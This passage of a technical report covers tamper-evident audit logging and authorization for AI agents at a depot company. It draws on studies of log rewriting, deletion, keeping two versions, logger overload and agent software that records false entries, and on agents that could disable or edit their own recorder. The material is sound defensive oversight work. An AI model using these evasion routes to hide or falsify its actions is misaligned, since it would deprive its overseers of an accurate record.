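Hooks can fill part of this gap. Oathpost's hook works with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developers run on their own machines. Before a tool runs, the hook sends the tool's name and input to the central decision service, which records its decision. The administrator's log contains the command the agent tried to run, but not everything the command did after the hook allowed it. If the hook returns no decision, the coding agent falls back on its own permission settings, and the central log has no decision for that action.

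### Concentrated risk

An attacker who takes over the gateway can use every credential it holds and leave the resulting orders out of the log. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that PayPal's gateway is a valuable target for this reason. They keep secrets in a separate store, put only the names of the secrets in the gateway's configuration, and use short-lived credentials for applications. Stealing the configuration therefore reveals no passwords, but an attacker who controls the running gateway can still request them. The depot company should therefore also ask its suppliers to cap daily orders on their side, because that limit would still apply if an attacker controlled the gateway.

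People who can change the gateway's rules have similar power. When one of PayPal's business units asks for a different spending limit, a central administrator has to approve the change, unless PayPal has allowed automatic approval for such changes. Administrators can't approve their own requests. The system saves each policy change in the same step as a record of who made it, so neither can be saved without the other.

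The gateway also accumulates private data. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete log may contain the user's full request, personal data that the agent retrieved and details of its permissions. They suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the company keeps the data.

For some uses, PayPal's gateway replaces personal and payment data with realistic substitutes before it sends a request to an outside model, then restores the originals in the reply. This hides most of the data from the model's vendor, although the gateway fails to detect some of it. It doesn't hide the data from PayPal's own staff, because the gateway has to process the originals to replace them.

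Finally, everyone has to trust the gateway's operator. Putting different teams in charge of the rules and the log protects against one dishonest employee, but not against a dishonest operator.

Suppliers' records provide a partial check on the gateway's log. If a supplier has an order that the log lacks, someone either bypassed the gateway or removed the entry. But suppliers have no record of the actions that the gateway refused or the customer records that agents read inside the company. Detecting changes to those log entries depends on other evidence held outside the company.

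## Making changes to the log detectable

Most AI agents log to an ordinary text file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious tool can overwrite such a file, whereas operating systems restrict who may write to their logs and can make files append-only. Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises an agent could therefore erase the evidence. They add that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

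Moving the log to a gateway keeps it away from the agents, but the gateway's administrators can still edit the database. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who holds a small piece of earlier evidence detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. This invented log covers three of the buying agent's actions, with hashes shortened to four characters.

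| Entry | Record | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10, order for €560, allowed | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:20, order for €900, refused | 3f9a | b172 |
| 3 | 14:25, stock level read | b172 | 0c5e |

If someone changes €560 to €60, the hash of entry 1 changes too, perhaps to 91d4. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3f9a, so the two hashes no longer match. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry also has a number. The verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a wrong link or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

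Someone can get around this check by deleting entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 still match each other, or by changing entry 1 and recomputing every later hash. *AuditWeave* (2026), a system that records AI-assisted work in a hash chain, handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, rewriting the depot company's 43.2 million records for a day would take about 16 minutes.

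Signing each entry stops people who don't have the signing key from rewriting the chain. It doesn't stop them from removing entries from the end, because a shorter chain of signed entries is still valid. Sahu acknowledges this limitation in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026). Anyone who controls the signing program can also sign a rewritten chain.

To detect either change, someone outside the system has to keep a record of the number of entries and the latest hash. Brian Kuan, who developed the open-source agent recorder described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, recommends this. Without that outside record, a company could delete the entries for a day it wanted to hide, recompute the hashes and hand over a log that passes every check.

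### Erasing old keys

A server can't send its latest hash to an outsider after every action, especially when it is offline. An intruder who takes over the server can use its signing key to rewrite every entry made since the last hash was sent, unless the server has erased the keys that signed those entries.

The server uses a new key for each entry. It computes an authentication code, or tag, for the entry, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and then erases the current one:

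```
tag1 = HMAC(K1, entry 1)     K2 = H(K1)     erase K1
tag2 = HMAC(K2, entry 2)     K3 = H(K2)     erase K2
tag3 = HMAC(K3, entry 3)     K4 = H(K3)     erase K3
```

An auditor keeps a copy of K1 somewhere else and can recompute every key and tag from it. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only K4. They can use it to forge entry 4 and later entries. But nobody knows a practical way to compute K3 from K4, so they can't forge a tag for a changed version of entry 3.

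Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity. *NovaFabric* (2026) explains that a well-known design, published by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999, protects earlier entries on an untrusted machine. The old keys must be erased everywhere, because a backup or a saved copy of the server's memory could still contain K1.

Cutting off the end remains a problem if the server stores each tag beside its entry. The intruder can delete entry 3 and tag3, and what remains is valid. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, solve this in a system called Nitro by combining all the tags into one running tag:

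running tag after entry 3 = tag1 ⊕ tag2 ⊕ tag3

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, an operation that anyone who knows one of the inputs can undo. To remove entry 3, the intruder would have to cancel tag3 from the running tag, and computing tag3 requires the erased key K3. Nitro also saves the running tag from time to time, so an auditor can tell roughly where tampering began. It encrypts these saved copies because otherwise an intruder could put back an old one and delete everything after it.

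Nitro computes each tag inside the operating system's kernel as the event happens. Many other loggers queue events first, so an intruder who gains control quickly enough can change an event before it is tagged.

The weakness of this approach is that anyone with K1 can produce a valid log of events that never happened. The depot company's own staff will normally have set up the server, so a dishonest operator could have kept a copy of K1. Erasing keys therefore protects the log from a later intruder but not from such an operator.

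### Proving things about a large log

A hash chain is also inconvenient for auditors. To confirm that a log with a known latest hash contains the 14:10 order, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that order to the end. On a busy day, that could mean reading most of the company's 86 GB of records, nearly all of them irrelevant.

A Merkle tree makes this check much smaller. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

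```
                    root = H(h12, h34)
                   /                  \
        h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /          \             /          \
   h1 = H(E1)   h2 = H(E2)   h3 = H(E3)   h4 = H(E4)
```

An auditor who already has the root wants to know whether the log contains E3. The keeper sends E3 together with h4 and h12. The auditor then:

1. Hashes E3 to get h3.
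2. Hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the root.

If the results match, E3 is in the log and nobody has changed it since the keeper computed the root. The auditor didn't need to see E1, E2 or E4. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. The depot company's daily log has between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶ entries, so a proof of inclusion needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

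The keeper can also prove that a newer log extends an older one. If the auditor saved the root when the log had only three entries, that root was H(h12, h3). The keeper now sends h12, h3 and h4, and the auditor makes two comparisons:

- H(h12, h3) should equal the saved root.
- H(h12, H(h3, h4)) should equal the new root.

Both calculations use the same h12 and h3, so the first three entries can't have changed. If the keeper had altered E1, h12 would be different, and no set of hashes would satisfy both comparisons. For a full day's log, this proof needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

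Crosby and Wallach described efficient trees for both kinds of proof in 2009. *NovaFabric* notes that Certificate Transparency later used such trees across the internet. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Site owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their sites without permission.

These trees are practical on small machines too. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) tested one designed for devices with little memory. The tree processed more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records, so a depot's server could easily keep up.

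### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest keeper can maintain two logs instead of altering one that someone has already checked. After a hijacked agent pays a criminal's bank account, the company could show its insurer a log with the payment and an investigator a log without it. Each log would have its own root, and every proof would be correct.

Signed log heads make it risky for the keeper to show different people different versions of the log. Each head states the number of entries, the root and the time, and is signed by the keeper. If the insurer and the investigator compare heads that have the same number of entries but different roots, the keeper's signatures prove misconduct. If the numbers differ, the insurer and the investigator can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the keeper can't produce if the logs conflict.

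But they may never meet, and the investigator may not know that the insurer has a log head. A witness does the comparing for them. Each time the keeper wants a new head countersigned, it sends the head with a proof that the log extends the last one the witness signed. The witness then:

1. Verifies the keeper's signature.
2. Checks that the log hasn't become shorter.
3. Checks the proof against the head it stored last time.
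4. Stores the new head and countersigns it.

An honest witness never countersigns both versions, because neither log extends the other. An oversight body that accepts only countersigned heads is therefore protected even if it has never contacted the insurer. The witness receives only hashes, the number of entries and the time, not the records themselves.

A dishonest witness could sign both versions, so it's better to use several. If a valid head needs k countersignatures from n witnesses, any two valid heads share at least 2k − n of them. If three of five witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness could be enough to let the keeper produce a second valid version. If four of five must sign, the keeper would need at least three dishonest witnesses, but no new head could become valid while two witnesses were offline.

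Witnesses also have to be independent of the operator. Kuan is right that a witness you run yourself proves nothing to your customers, though he has a reason to stress this because he plans to fund his project by selling a witness service.

The time between heads also matters. If the depot company gets a countersignature once a minute, it could still rewrite about 30,000 recent records without contradicting any head. A countersignature every ten seconds would cut this to 5,000.

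A timestamp authority, which signs a hash together with the time, is a weaker substitute. Its signature proves that a log head existed by a certain time, but the authority doesn't compare that head with earlier ones, so the log's keeper could get valid timestamps for two conflicting logs. Publishing the heads works better, as long as everyone checks the same place.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in a recorder for agents. It captures each tool call as a structured event and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the new root with the previous batch's result:

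R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the root of batch t, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The recorder publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next published value no longer fits the one before it. The ledger receives only hashes, so the events stay private.

The researchers tested the recorder on a synthetic workload of up to 10,000 tool calls, including file edits, shell commands, database queries and delegations. About 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others. They added the protections one at a time and repeated the timing test 30 times on a single Apple computer.

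| Protections | Median time per event | Time that 99% of events stayed within | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 0.020 ms | 0.031 ms | 272 bytes |
| Structured events and hash chain | 0.048 ms | 0.077 ms | 477 bytes |
| Merkle trees added | 0.049 ms | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| Publication added | 0.048 ms | 30 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system therefore added about 0.027 ms to a typical event and nearly doubled the storage. The long delays occur when the recorder finishes a batch and signs the transaction that publishes the result. At the depot company's peak, the recorder would do this 20 times a second. If it did all the work one step at a time, it would be busy about 70% of the time, so the company should move the signing to a separate process, as the researchers also suggest. The full system added about 0.014 ms per action across 38 real actions by a coding agent.

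Publishing results for 100,000 events would cost a projected $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a layer 2 network, which settles its transactions on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and then assumed prices, so the dollar amounts will change with the market.

The cost depends on the number of publications rather than the number of events. With a batch of 100, the depot company would publish 432,000 times a day, which would cost about $990 a day on the layer 2 network. Publishing once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day.

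The researchers also altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions and checked which protections detected the change.

| Attack | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Publication added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree did, but only because the test left the original hashes in place. An intruder who controlled the server could have changed an event and recomputed the tree. The final column matters most in practice, because the company has no protection against such an intruder until the recorder publishes a result.

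An operator can delay publication to gain time to rewrite the log, so someone has to notice when a result is late. Auditors also need to know in advance which ledger account belongs to the company, or the company could publish two versions under two accounts.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on an intermediary. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. The depot company knows its insurer, auditors and main suppliers, so it could ask several of them to act as witnesses instead of using a blockchain.

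### When logging can't keep up

The depot company's agents take at most 2,000 actions a second, which is easy to record. An agent that runs its own programs is harder to record, because each program can make a great many system calls (requests to the operating system). A complete record of what happened in a sandbox may have to include all of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of logging on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. They ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel.

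| System | Share of log data lost in the seven stress tests |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, which has no protection against tampering | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2.2% |

Adding tags to eAudit made it lose far more data, so QuickLog2 wasn't the only cause of the loss. Nitro avoids most of the loss by giving each processor core its own key and running tag, and by shortening entries, which fell from an average of 850 bytes to 24 in one test. It also added 10 to 25 times less work than QuickLog2 in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times less with ordinary programs such as a web browser.

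The tests deliberately overloaded the machines, and a depot server would rarely be that busy. But an attacker could overload one to make the logger drop the entries that matter, so the company should run the same kind of test on its own servers before relying on their logs.

### Proposed formats

An auditor who works with several companies would like them all to use one log format. At least seven proposals for such a format exist as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author replaces it, and the organisation hasn't necessarily approved it.

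Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies a hash chain with optional signatures. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects a second record of the result afterwards. Sahu requires a signature on every record and wants verification to work without a network.

The two drafts also differ in what they hash. The same JSON record can be written with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, which changes its hash. Sharif requires software to convert each record to a standard form before hashing it. Sahu hashes the previous line exactly as the signer wrote it, so verifiers don't need to agree on a standard form to check the chain.

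*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a session's log into one file with a program that verifies it. But each entry's hash covers only details such as the tool's name, the time and the cost, not the tool's inputs or outputs. Someone could therefore change the bank account in a recorded payment without breaking the chain of hashes. The signature would still verify, because it covers only those hashes.

Under Sharif's draft, when someone has a legal right to have their data erased, the company replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the original's hash, and verifiers accept the broken link. The draft doesn't provide a way to check that the deletion was legitimate, so an intruder could erase a record and label the deletion a privacy request. *aiAuthZ* avoids the broken link by putting only a hash of the private data into the chain, so the company can delete the data without changing the entry.

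The other four drafts deal more with who keeps the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) both build on SCITT, a general architecture for services that register signed statements and issue receipts for them. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes an overall architecture but no record format.

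| Draft | Date of version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Sahu | 16 August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Toraman | 15 August 2026 | 16 February 2027 |
| Hood | May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Emirdag | 13 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Stone | March 2026 | September 2026 |

All seven come from individuals rather than a working group of the task force. Two related documents have more standing. The SCITT architecture became a published RFC in June 2026, and a working group has taken up AIMS, a draft on identity for AI agents. AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident, according to Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

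European law adds some pressure to settle on a format, though less than Sharif's draft suggests. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems. According to Zhao, a regulation adopted in July postponed them to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others.

The depot company can choose a format without waiting for a standard and convert copies later. It would need to keep the original files too, because converting a record changes its hash.

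### Keeping the agent away from the recorder

A log can pass every check and still be false, because hashes and signatures protect only what the recorder wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then changed the software around the model so that it recorded false information. In 14 runs, the software left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

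Zhao notes that a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28. But Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for agents and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other thirteen kept no such log. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to classify the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

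The recorder should therefore be a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, with its own signing key. It should copy each tool call as it passes through, rather than rely on the agent's description of what it did. The agent must not be able to edit the log, read the key, change the recorder's settings or stop the program. This is easy to get wrong when an agent has a command line, because the agent can then do anything its user account allows, and the recorder often runs under the same account.

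Sharif's draft allows agents with weak identities to write their own records but recommends an independent recorder for the rest. It argues that whoever runs such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That's true of an outsider, but not of the depot company's own staff. Witnesses limit what the staff can change later, but not what they tell the recorder to write.

These methods also can't reveal an action that never reached the recorder or restore a log that someone has destroyed. If an intruder deletes a day's records, the signed log heads prove that 43.2 million entries existed but don't show what they contained. Some systems send each event directly to a device that can't overwrite it, but Zhao and colleagues found that these systems need special hardware and slow the machine down. For most companies, it's more practical to copy the log every few minutes to storage that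 the gateway's administrators have no permission to delete.

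## Combining local checks with a central record

In a mixed design, the depot's server decides whether to allow an action and records the decision before acting on it, then sends the record to a central log when it can. This lets the depot keep making decisions when it loses its connection and can't use a gateway, and it gives head office a record that local checks alone might not provide.

### One order in the mixed design

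Suppose the buying agent in Lyon asks to order brake pads for €560. The depot's server takes these steps:

1. It saves a fixed copy of the order and gives this attempt its own identifier.
2. It checks the token, the nonce, the list of cancelled permissions and the depot's share of the budget.
3. It writes a signed, numbered record of the order and the decision, and waits until the disk has stored it.
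4. It sends the copy of the order that it saved in step 1.
5. It adds the outcome, which can be "accepted", "rejected" or "unknown".
6. It sends the record to the central log, and keeps its own copy at least until the log confirms receipt.

The fixed copy prevents the agent from changing the order after the check. *PACE* freezes each call in the same way, and its record also includes calls that were sent but whose results are unknown. If the record had no "unknown" outcome, the server might report an order as failed when the parts are already on their way.

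*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a similar broker for coding agents, which writes one record before each allowed operation and another afterwards. The operation doesn't run if the broker can't write the first record. If it can't write the second, the broker reports the failure but can't undo the operation.

Shaw tested whether recording before answering works when other parts of the system fail. The 70 test runs included 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a cut network and a full disk. The requesting program kept its own list of every answer it received. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and the log contained each of those decisions exactly once.

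Shaw then repeated the database crash with a setting that confirms a write before it reaches the disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the program had already received. Its hash chain still passed verification each time because the missing entries were the newest. That setting is therefore unsuitable for a depot's record. The tests covered crashed software but not a power cut. Shaw also built both the system and the program that checked it.

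Writing to disk before every action limits how fast a server can work. On Shaw's laptop, one log handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. At the company's peak of 2,000 actions a second, a single central log would be far too slow. It would also be too slow for an average depot's 50 actions a second, because each action needs two writes and Shaw's log could take only about 77 writes a second. The depot could save several entries to disk together, which Shaw suggests but hasn't measured. A simpler record would also help, since adding one line to an ordinary file and forcing it to disk took 0.09 ms.

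### Sending the records later

A decision and its outcome are counted here as one record, which takes up about 2 KB. At a peak rate of 50 records per second, a depot that sends its records every 10 seconds could lose up to 500 unsent records in a fire. Sending them every second would reduce this to 50.

If the depot is disconnected for eight hours at the average rate of 12.5 actions a second, it builds up 12.5 × 28,800 = 360,000 records, or about 720 MB. A 10-megabit line could send them in about ten minutes. Three days of records would take up about 6.5 GB, so storage shouldn't be a problem. If the disk fills up, the server should stop acting. Shaw's system did this, and resumed within a second of getting more space.

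The greater risk is that the only copy is in one building for eight hours. A second machine there protects against a broken disk but not against a fire. Someone who controls the server could also rewrite the whole backlog before sending it. If the depot can still reach its suppliers, it can include its latest record number and hash in each order. The suppliers then hold evidence that would expose later changes to those records.

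The central log should add its own arrival time to each record, because anyone who steals a depot's signing key can backdate records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes rejecting any record that reaches the log after the owner has cancelled the key, whatever date the record carries. This rule would be too strict for the depots. If head office cancelled Lyon's key at noon, the rule would reject honest records made that morning that arrived at four. Head office should instead mark records that arrive after the cancellation as doubtful and compare them with suppliers' records.

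### Finding gaps

Numbering makes missing records visible. Suppose head office has received these entries from Lyon during a quiet night:

| Number | Time in Lyon | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4117 | 02:10:04 | Stock level read |
| 4118 | 02:10:14 | Nothing to report |
| 4120 | 02:10:34 | Nothing to report |

Entry 4119 is missing, so head office asks Lyon to send it again. If Lyon can't, someone has lost or deleted it.

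The "nothing to report" messages matter most when agents are idle. Without them, someone could delete the last order of the evening and head office wouldn't find a gap until the next action, perhaps the following morning. With a message every 10 seconds, head office can raise an alarm after 30 seconds of silence, though it can't tell from the alarm whether the line is broken or the recorder has stopped. When the connection returns, Lyon has to supply every missing number, including those of the quiet messages, which could number up to 2,880 after an eight-hour outage.

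Gaps in the numbering can appear only among actions the system records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering five kinds of event separately: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory and delegations. An order that an agent places directly with the supplier never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their recorder. They suggest running it on hardware that can prove which program is running, which would let outsiders confirm that nobody had modified the recorder, but they haven't built this.

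Zhao points out that one authentic record of a forbidden payment can disprove a company's claim that its agents never made one. The company's own records can't prove the claim, even if they are all intact, because the company may have left a payment out. Proving it requires independent records in which any such payment would appear.

### Comparing records from both sides

The supplier already has such records for orders. If each order carries the attempt identifier from step 1, the company can compare the two sets every day.

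| Depot's record | Supplier's record | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Order accepted | Same order | Both sides agree |
| None | An order | An agent bypassed the server, or someone removed the record |
| Order accepted | None | Someone invented the outcome, or the supplier lost the order |
| Outcome unknown | An order | The confirmation got lost |
| €560 | €5,600 | One side changed the amount or recorded it wrongly |

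Before treating a mismatch as suspicious, head office should wait for records from disconnected depots.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies the same idea to data that agents can change. The test compares the data before and after an agent's work. Every change must match a record of an approved and completed action, and vice versa. This can expose unrecorded changes and invented records. But the test matches only the operation and its target, so it would miss the wrong amount in the last row. Changes made by staff also need their own records, or they will look like violations. The test can't detect an agent that only read the data, so for sensitive reads the database itself has to keep a log, preferably under administrators who don't run the agents.

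Sometimes no single record is complete. If the supplier numbers every order consecutively, the last number is the total. Otherwise, the company can estimate how many actions are missing with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the actions in the first, so it probably contains about 80% of all actions, which would make the total about 1,000. Together, the logs contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

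This calculation assumes that the logs lose records independently, and they may not. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a method of this kind on a system whose logs lost records by themselves. With two activity logs alone, the estimated range contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the final state of the data raised this to 269. These figures exclude 23 runs with integrity problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. For the depots, a stock count or a bank statement could be more useful than a third activity log.

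### Who signs the record

In Prakash's protocol, an agent can add a completion record that contains a hash of the result and the cost. By default, the agent that did the work signs it, so a manipulated agent can sign a false account. The protocol also allows the delegating agent or an outsider to check the result and countersign the record. A countersignature helps only if the signer has looked at something other than the agent's own report, such as the supplier's confirmation.

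The software that runs the agent is a better signer, provided the model can't access the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), this software runs each tool and creates a receipt with a shared-key authentication code. If the model refers to a tool call that never happened, no receipt will match it. But these receipts are weak evidence for outsiders because the key is shared.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* uses public-key signatures instead. The company's software signs a hash of the exact message its agent sent. If the software does this correctly, the signature proves what the message contained, but a harmful message also gets a valid signature.

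The paper also examines key theft. If only the company receiving delegated work signs the record of the delegation, a thief who steals its key can claim that any other company delegated the task to that company. Requiring both companies to sign prevents this unless the thief has both keys. The delegating company's signing service must then be online when the delegation happens, and the delegation fails if the service refuses to sign or doesn't reply.

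In 30 test tasks, this evidence took up 2,096 bytes per task. Creating it took 11.6 ms on average and verifying it took 16.7 ms, compared with 681 ms for the model to write its answer. Everything ran on one computer, so these times don't include the network delays that real companies would have.

Figuera argues that the service receiving the call should sign the record, because it observed the call and has no part in running the agent. Under Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes, the supplier would sign a receipt for each order, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The permission token contains the owner's encryption key, protected by the issuer's signature, so a hijacked agent can't substitute another key. A receipt is 467 bytes and takes 0.45 ms to create, and the owner can check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of processor time.

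Sello has its own gaps. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, and a supplier could help a dishonest operator by signing false ones. The log's operator could also return only ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that selected services send regular messages even when no agent calls them, so that a missing message would raise suspicion, but hasn't built this. As of May 2026, no services had adopted Sello, and Figuera says they had no reason to.

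The depot company doesn't need to wait for Sello. Its own servers can sign every record, and it can ask its largest suppliers to sign their order confirmations. If a supplier won't sign, the company can still compare its records with the supplier's ordinary invoices, though these are weaker evidence in a dispute.

### Sorting actions by risk

Some actions should require more than a depot's own decision. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reads, a check at the server for medium-risk actions, and fresh approval from a person for payments, deletions, outside messages, permission changes and software deployments. These categories are based mainly on an action's consequences. Depots also have to consider shared information, because an otherwise harmless order can exceed a limit that several depots share.

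The company can ask these questions about each kind of action, in order, and stop at the first "yes":

1. Could it do serious harm that nobody can undo? A person should approve the exact action.
2. Does the decision depend on what other nodes have done? A gateway should decide, unless the company has given this node its own share of the budget or named it in the token.
3. Would the company need the record even if an attacker erased the node? The node can decide, but it should wait for the central log to confirm that it has stored the record.

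If every answer is "no", the node can decide, write its own record and send it later.

| Setting | Decide locally, send the record later | Decide locally, but record centrally first | Use a gateway or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | Read stock levels, order from the usual supplier within the depot's budget | Place an unusually large order, refund a customer | Pay a new bank account, send customer records outside, spend from an undivided budget |
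| Coding agents in one company | Read ordinary source code, edit a private copy, run tests in a sandbox | Install a new package, change shared code | Release software to customers, delete a database, read passwords |
| Agents trading between companies | Look up prices, request a quote | Accept an offer within an agreed limit | Trade with a new partner, change payment details, exceed the limit |

At the depots, most actions belong in the first column, so they continue during an outage. Actions in the other two columns have to wait. Waiting for the central log gives the company a record that a hijacked depot server can't erase, but it doesn't improve the decision itself. A hijacked server could also skip the wait, so for refunds and large orders, the service that carries them out should require signed confirmation from the central log.

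Coding agents often run on a laptop that the developer controls, so the developer may be able to switch off the local recorder. The server that holds the shared code can keep its own record of every change, which the company can compare with the agents' records. The server's record doesn't cover files an agent read or commands it ran on the laptop. The most sensitive data and passwords should therefore stay off the laptop, behind a service that checks and logs each request.

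Companies that trade with each other have no shared gateway, so each has to keep its own central log. Before a deal takes effect, both companies should record the same terms, sign them and exchange copies. They also have to agree which of them keeps the authoritative count for a single-use offer or a shared limit. The seller is the natural choice, because it delivers the goods and can refuse a second order. The buyer should still enforce its own spending limit, since the seller has little reason to enforce it.

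The server, not the agent, should categorize each action based on the tool and the action's exact details, and it should treat unknown tools as high-risk. *PACE* counts an action as low-risk only if it is reversible, sends nothing out and has no lasting side effects. By that standard, a routine order for brake pads isn't low-risk, so the depot company accepts some risk by allowing it offline. This is reasonable if the budget limits the loss and the depot can return the parts.

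The last column should be short, because even if only one in 100,000 of the company's 43.2 million daily actions needs a person's approval, managers get 432 requests a day, or about 11 per depot. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to approve them mechanically. They recommend showing the exact operation, its recipient and the sources that influenced it, and letting the person approve it once, narrow it or refuse it. They also warn that an attacker could flood the slower checks with borderline actions, so each agent needs a limit on how many it can submit.

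### Comparison with three existing arrangements

Surapani and colleagues rate three arrangements against their seven requirements: MCP tool servers with OAuth inside a single organisation, Amazon Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow between two companies that share no identity system or log. They base the ratings on specifications and product documentation rather than tests.

The last column of the table applies the same requirements to the mixed design, but without a rating, because nobody has tested the whole combination.

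| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Between companies | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a person | Partial | Substantial | None | The token and the record contain the delegation chain |
| State what the person delegated | Substantial | Partial | None | The token contains the limits, but not the full intention |
| Narrow permissions at each step | None | None | None | Each grant can only narrow the one before |
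| Limit the combined use of information | None | None | None | Budgets limit money, but not what an agent can infer |
| End permissions on time | Substantial | Substantial | None | Tokens expire, but cancellations reach offline depots late |
| Check every action before it runs | Substantial | Substantial | None | The server checks every action that goes through it |
| Keep a record that resists tampering | Partial | Substantial | None | Outsiders hold log heads, but recent records remain exposed |

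The mixed design's clearest advantage is in narrowing permissions. In Bedrock, an agent called by another agent works under permissions that the company gave to a shared role, not under a narrower version of what the user delegated. Surapani and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to credentials passing between components without a description of the task. The mixed design's tokens carry some of that description, such as the supplier, the part and the amount.

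The pre-deployment checklist has eight questions, and the depot company should answer each with evidence such as a log entry or a test result. The company could show that the system itself traces actions to a person, that a second agent's permission is narrower than the first's, and that payments face a stricter check than reading. Whether a cancellation also stops pending work depends on the suppliers. Whether a manager understands each approval, and whether a user can later contest an action, depends on the approval screen and what the records contain.

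Surapani and colleagues expect most deployments to struggle with the other two questions. The first is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions. The depot can avoid that dependence by calculating the amount and the risk category itself. The second is whether two permitted tools could together reveal more than the task requires. The mixed design has no general solution to this problem, although sending all outside messages through a gateway removes one way for the information to leave.

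### Acceptance tests

Before relying on the system, the company should run these five tests under normal load. The pass marks suit the depots, but other organisations may need stricter ones.

| Test | What to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Disconnect Lyon from head office for eight hours and crash its database once during that time | Every action that ran has a record, no action that needs head office ran, and all 360,000 or so records arrive exactly once within an hour of reconnection |
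| Use one token twice | Present the same single-use token in Lyon and Turin at the same moment, 1,000 times with a connection between them and 1,000 times without | The depot named in the token accepts it once each time, and the other depot never accepts it |
| Delete a record | Delete a record from the middle of the log, then the newest one that head office has received, then a whole hour, and rebuild the hashes each time | The verifier reports all three deletions |
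| Revoke a permission | Cancel a busy agent's permission while Lyon is connected, then repeat the test while it is offline and let the manager cancel it locally | Refusals begin within 60 seconds when connected and at the next action after a local cancellation, and no queued order goes out |
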